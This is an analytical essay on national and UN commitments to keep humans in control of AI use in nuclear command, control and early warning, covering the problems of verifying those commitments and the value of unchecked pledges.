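In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three countries, along with Russia and China, as nuclear-weapon states and commits them to pursue disarmament, while its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. That October, the Biden administration repeated the commitment in its own words, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

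Paul Dean of the State Department then called on China and Russia to match the American promise, as Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. China partly did so in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi issued a joint affirmation.

| State | Key wording | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
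| Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" stay under human control (2026) | Unclear |
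| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only through a 2024 summit document |

The biggest difference is the word "informing", which the Chinese statements lack. China could let software in a warning centre assess every track without human review and still keep to the Biden–Xi affirmation, as long as a person decided whether to launch. In a November 2025 white paper, China added that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", but that would not cover a warning satellite, which is not a weapon.

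Su and colleagues found that no state had fully specified which actions count as critical. The Trump administration dropped the word "critical" in its May 2026 version. The administration may have meant that a person must approve every step that informs the president, or only that a person must take part at some point in the process.

The narrower reading is more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". No staff could approve every item in such a stream. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" also doesn't cover a program that summarises radar reports, because it concerns weapons that engage targets.

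Russia described what it already does and made no promise about the future. People can play a "decisive role" in a system that is partly automatic. Even the disputed version of Perimeter with a sensor trigger might qualify, because leaders would decide when to switch it on. Pakistan endorsed a principle and urged other nuclear-armed states to adopt it. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France also endorsed the document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which uses the British and French wording.

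None of these statements requires a minimum time to decide or a separate source of evidence. During the war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If a Pakistani leader had ordered nuclear retaliation in that time, the order would still have been consistent with both countries' statements that a human would make the decision.

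### American law

A new leader can withdraw a policy statement, but the United States has also put a version of its promise into law. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

The wording is weaker than it first appears, because "should not compromise" expresses a policy rather than a prohibition. The principle also concerns what happens after the president decides, such as the missile crews' final actions, and leaves out the warning and advice that the executive branch's own promise covers. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed automatic mode, in which software would authorise a response that the president had chosen months earlier, might even satisfy the principle. If crews still had to launch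 the missiles by hand, the government could argue that people were taking positive action to execute a presidential decision.

Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House proposed a stricter rule in 2023. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a statement of policy because auditors can trace spending. The bill did not pass, and it too covered the launch but not the evidence used to decide on it.

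### The United Nations vote

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn the separate national statements into a common standard by proposing the text that became the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that people keep control and oversight of the whole NC3 network, from the sensors to the launch order, including systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States would report on these policies voluntarily and could withhold anything that might harm their security.

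The resolution is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, yet no nuclear-weapon state supported it. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

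Speaking for the three Western opponents, France said in its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This complaint has some basis, since the preamble mentions AI's benefits for disarmament and for risk reduction that supports it, but not for early warning. In the same statement, the three governments repeated their promise of human control.

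Others suspected broader motives. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the American vote as consistent with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying it feared a "global governance regime" for the technology. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

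The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records how some other countries explained their votes. India abstained because it thought that the subject needed more discussion, that governments lacked a shared understanding of the concepts, and that AI might improve NC3. Japan, which also abstained, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text neglected the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and left the follow-up vague. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway.

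The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, therefore describes the resolution as a platform for further talks despite the opposition. Countries in those talks will have trouble agreeing on terms. In a submission to the UN, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

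The United States, Russia and France included statements on human control in their national reports to the NPT review conference in spring 2026. Two groups of states without nuclear weapons had submitted papers beforehand. One group, which included Austria, warned of errors and "fast-tracked escalation", and the other, the Stockholm Initiative, warned of design flaws, biased data and misuse. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, as Perry World House recounts. The national statements therefore remained separate and separately worded.

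### Why nobody can easily check a promise about software

Arms control has traditionally relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but their warhead configurations differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did damage.

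Inspectors with access to a warning centre's computers could check whether they were running the program both sides had agreed on. They would calculate a short code from the installed program, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the code for the agreed version. A match would show only what was running at that moment, because staff could install another program within minutes of the inspectors' departure. A forbidden program, which fits on a memory stick, is also easier to hide than a missile force with its factories, vehicles and crews.

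The same program can also give people very different roles, as the Pentagon's planned software for identifying missile threats would. If a setting stored outside the program selects the role, the program's fingerprint would be the same whether or not an analyst had to approve each alert.

Inspectors would also need to know where to look. The American chain has more than 200 systems. Suppose that one of them contains a forbidden function and that inspectors examine ten systems, chosen at random, on each visit. Then

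chance of examining the right system on one visit = 10 / 200 = 5%

chance of examining it at least once in 20 visits = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even this assumes that the host has declared all its systems, that the function is not moved elsewhere and that the inspectors can recognise it. The host also has strong reasons to refuse such access. Inspectors who learned which readings trigger an alert, or which backup lines carry orders when the main ones fail, would know how to deceive the sensors or cut the forces off from their orders, and a more thorough inspection would reveal more that an attacker could use.

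Effective control also depends partly on conditions outside the software. A perfect copy of the code would not show whether officers have time to question an alert or whether their superiors punish them for doing so.

### Agreements that need less inspection

Governments can make some progress without inspecting each other's computers, and agreeing on definitions would be a good place to start. At present, two states could sign the same pledge and mean different things by it. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for awareness, planning and decision-making. A joint pledge about AI in NC3 would therefore cover more under the American definition than under the Chinese one.

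A more precise agreement could list functions, such as confirming an alert or drafting strike options, and specify what a person must do in each. States could do this without revealing technical secrets. India already publishes the outline of its command structure, in which a political council alone can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises. It could also state which of the executive council's tasks software may perform.

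Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states also identify which features of AI systems they find most destabilising, and set goals they can reach soon. Launching on warning could be one subject, since states that keep this option share an interest in avoiding false alarms from AI.

Governments would learn more from exchanges on testing than from definitions, but much less than from an inspection. Two governments could compare how they test software with missing or false data, without disclosing the results for any system in use. Fujimoto and Benz place such exchanges in the Cold War tradition of confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of numerical limits.

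Parallel declarations would be the simplest option, since each government would publish the same commitment without negotiating a treaty. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement but otherwise through coordinated action. The word "effective" would improve on existing statements if governments defined it, for example by requiring that whoever confirms an alert can consult a second source.

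Perry World House considers the obstacles to an agreement on military AI real but often overstated. Sceptics doubt that diplomacy can keep up with AI, or that governments will give up flexibility while the technology is young. Perry World House argues that armed forces are slow to adopt AI, so an agreement reached now could still shape how they use it. It adds that much military AI comes from private companies, so negotiators could refer to commercial testing practices that are already partly public, without disclosing classified programs.

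This makes agreement look more feasible, though more so for some functions than others. Slow adoption leaves time to negotiate over AI advisers for presidents, which are still in development, but less time to negotiate over data analysis if AI is already integral to STRATCOM's work. Slow adoption also doesn't make an agreement easier to check.

### Whether an unchecked promise is worth having

How much one government should learn from another's promise depends on how readily a dishonest government would make it. Suppose that, before any statement, a rival seems 80 per cent likely to keep people in control, and that a rival who means to do so will certainly say so. If s is the chance that a rival who does not mean it would make the same statement, then

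probability that the rival means it = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × s)

A sentence in a white paper is easy to write, so s might be 0.9, and the probability would rise only from 80 to 82 per cent. If the rival published a detailed list of functions and let foreign officers watch an exercise, s might be 0.3, and the probability would rise to 93 per cent. A determined government could stage an exercise, and these figures are invented, but they show why exchanges on testing would reassure a rival more than another general statement.

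A promise can also change the behaviour of the state that makes it. Officials who oppose a risky program can cite it, and legislators can write it into law, as Congress partly did. The American commitment has survived a change of administration, even though the two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy. Other states adopted similar language after the United States asked them to, though the request may not have been what persuaded them.

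Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the launch decision, since few would want a machine or a distant officer to start a nuclear war without them. A promise about that decision is therefore fairly believable without inspection, but it also changes little. The same leaders want speed in warning and advice, so a promise about those functions would go against their interests. Most existing statements are vaguest about these functions.

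This is why critics say the pledges give false assurance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the statements about the launch decision a step in the right direction, but points out that an AI warning system could still report an attack that is not happening. People who hear that "a human will always decide" may think someone has dealt with this danger too. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account.

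The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. States that trusted the ban were worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. A false promise about AI in early warning would do less harm of this kind, since no sensible government would dismantle its defences because of it. The greater risk is that governments treat their own promises as proof that their systems are safe.

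Legislators and auditors with security clearances are in the best position to test that, because they can examine warning software, question its operators and watch exercises without revealing weaknesses to an enemy. US fail-safe reviews have shown that outsiders can get such access. A government could then publish which functions the reviewers examined and whether they found a person able to refuse at each one. Foreign governments would still have to take the findings on trust, and reviewers in China, Russia or North Korea would have far less freedom to report a failure.
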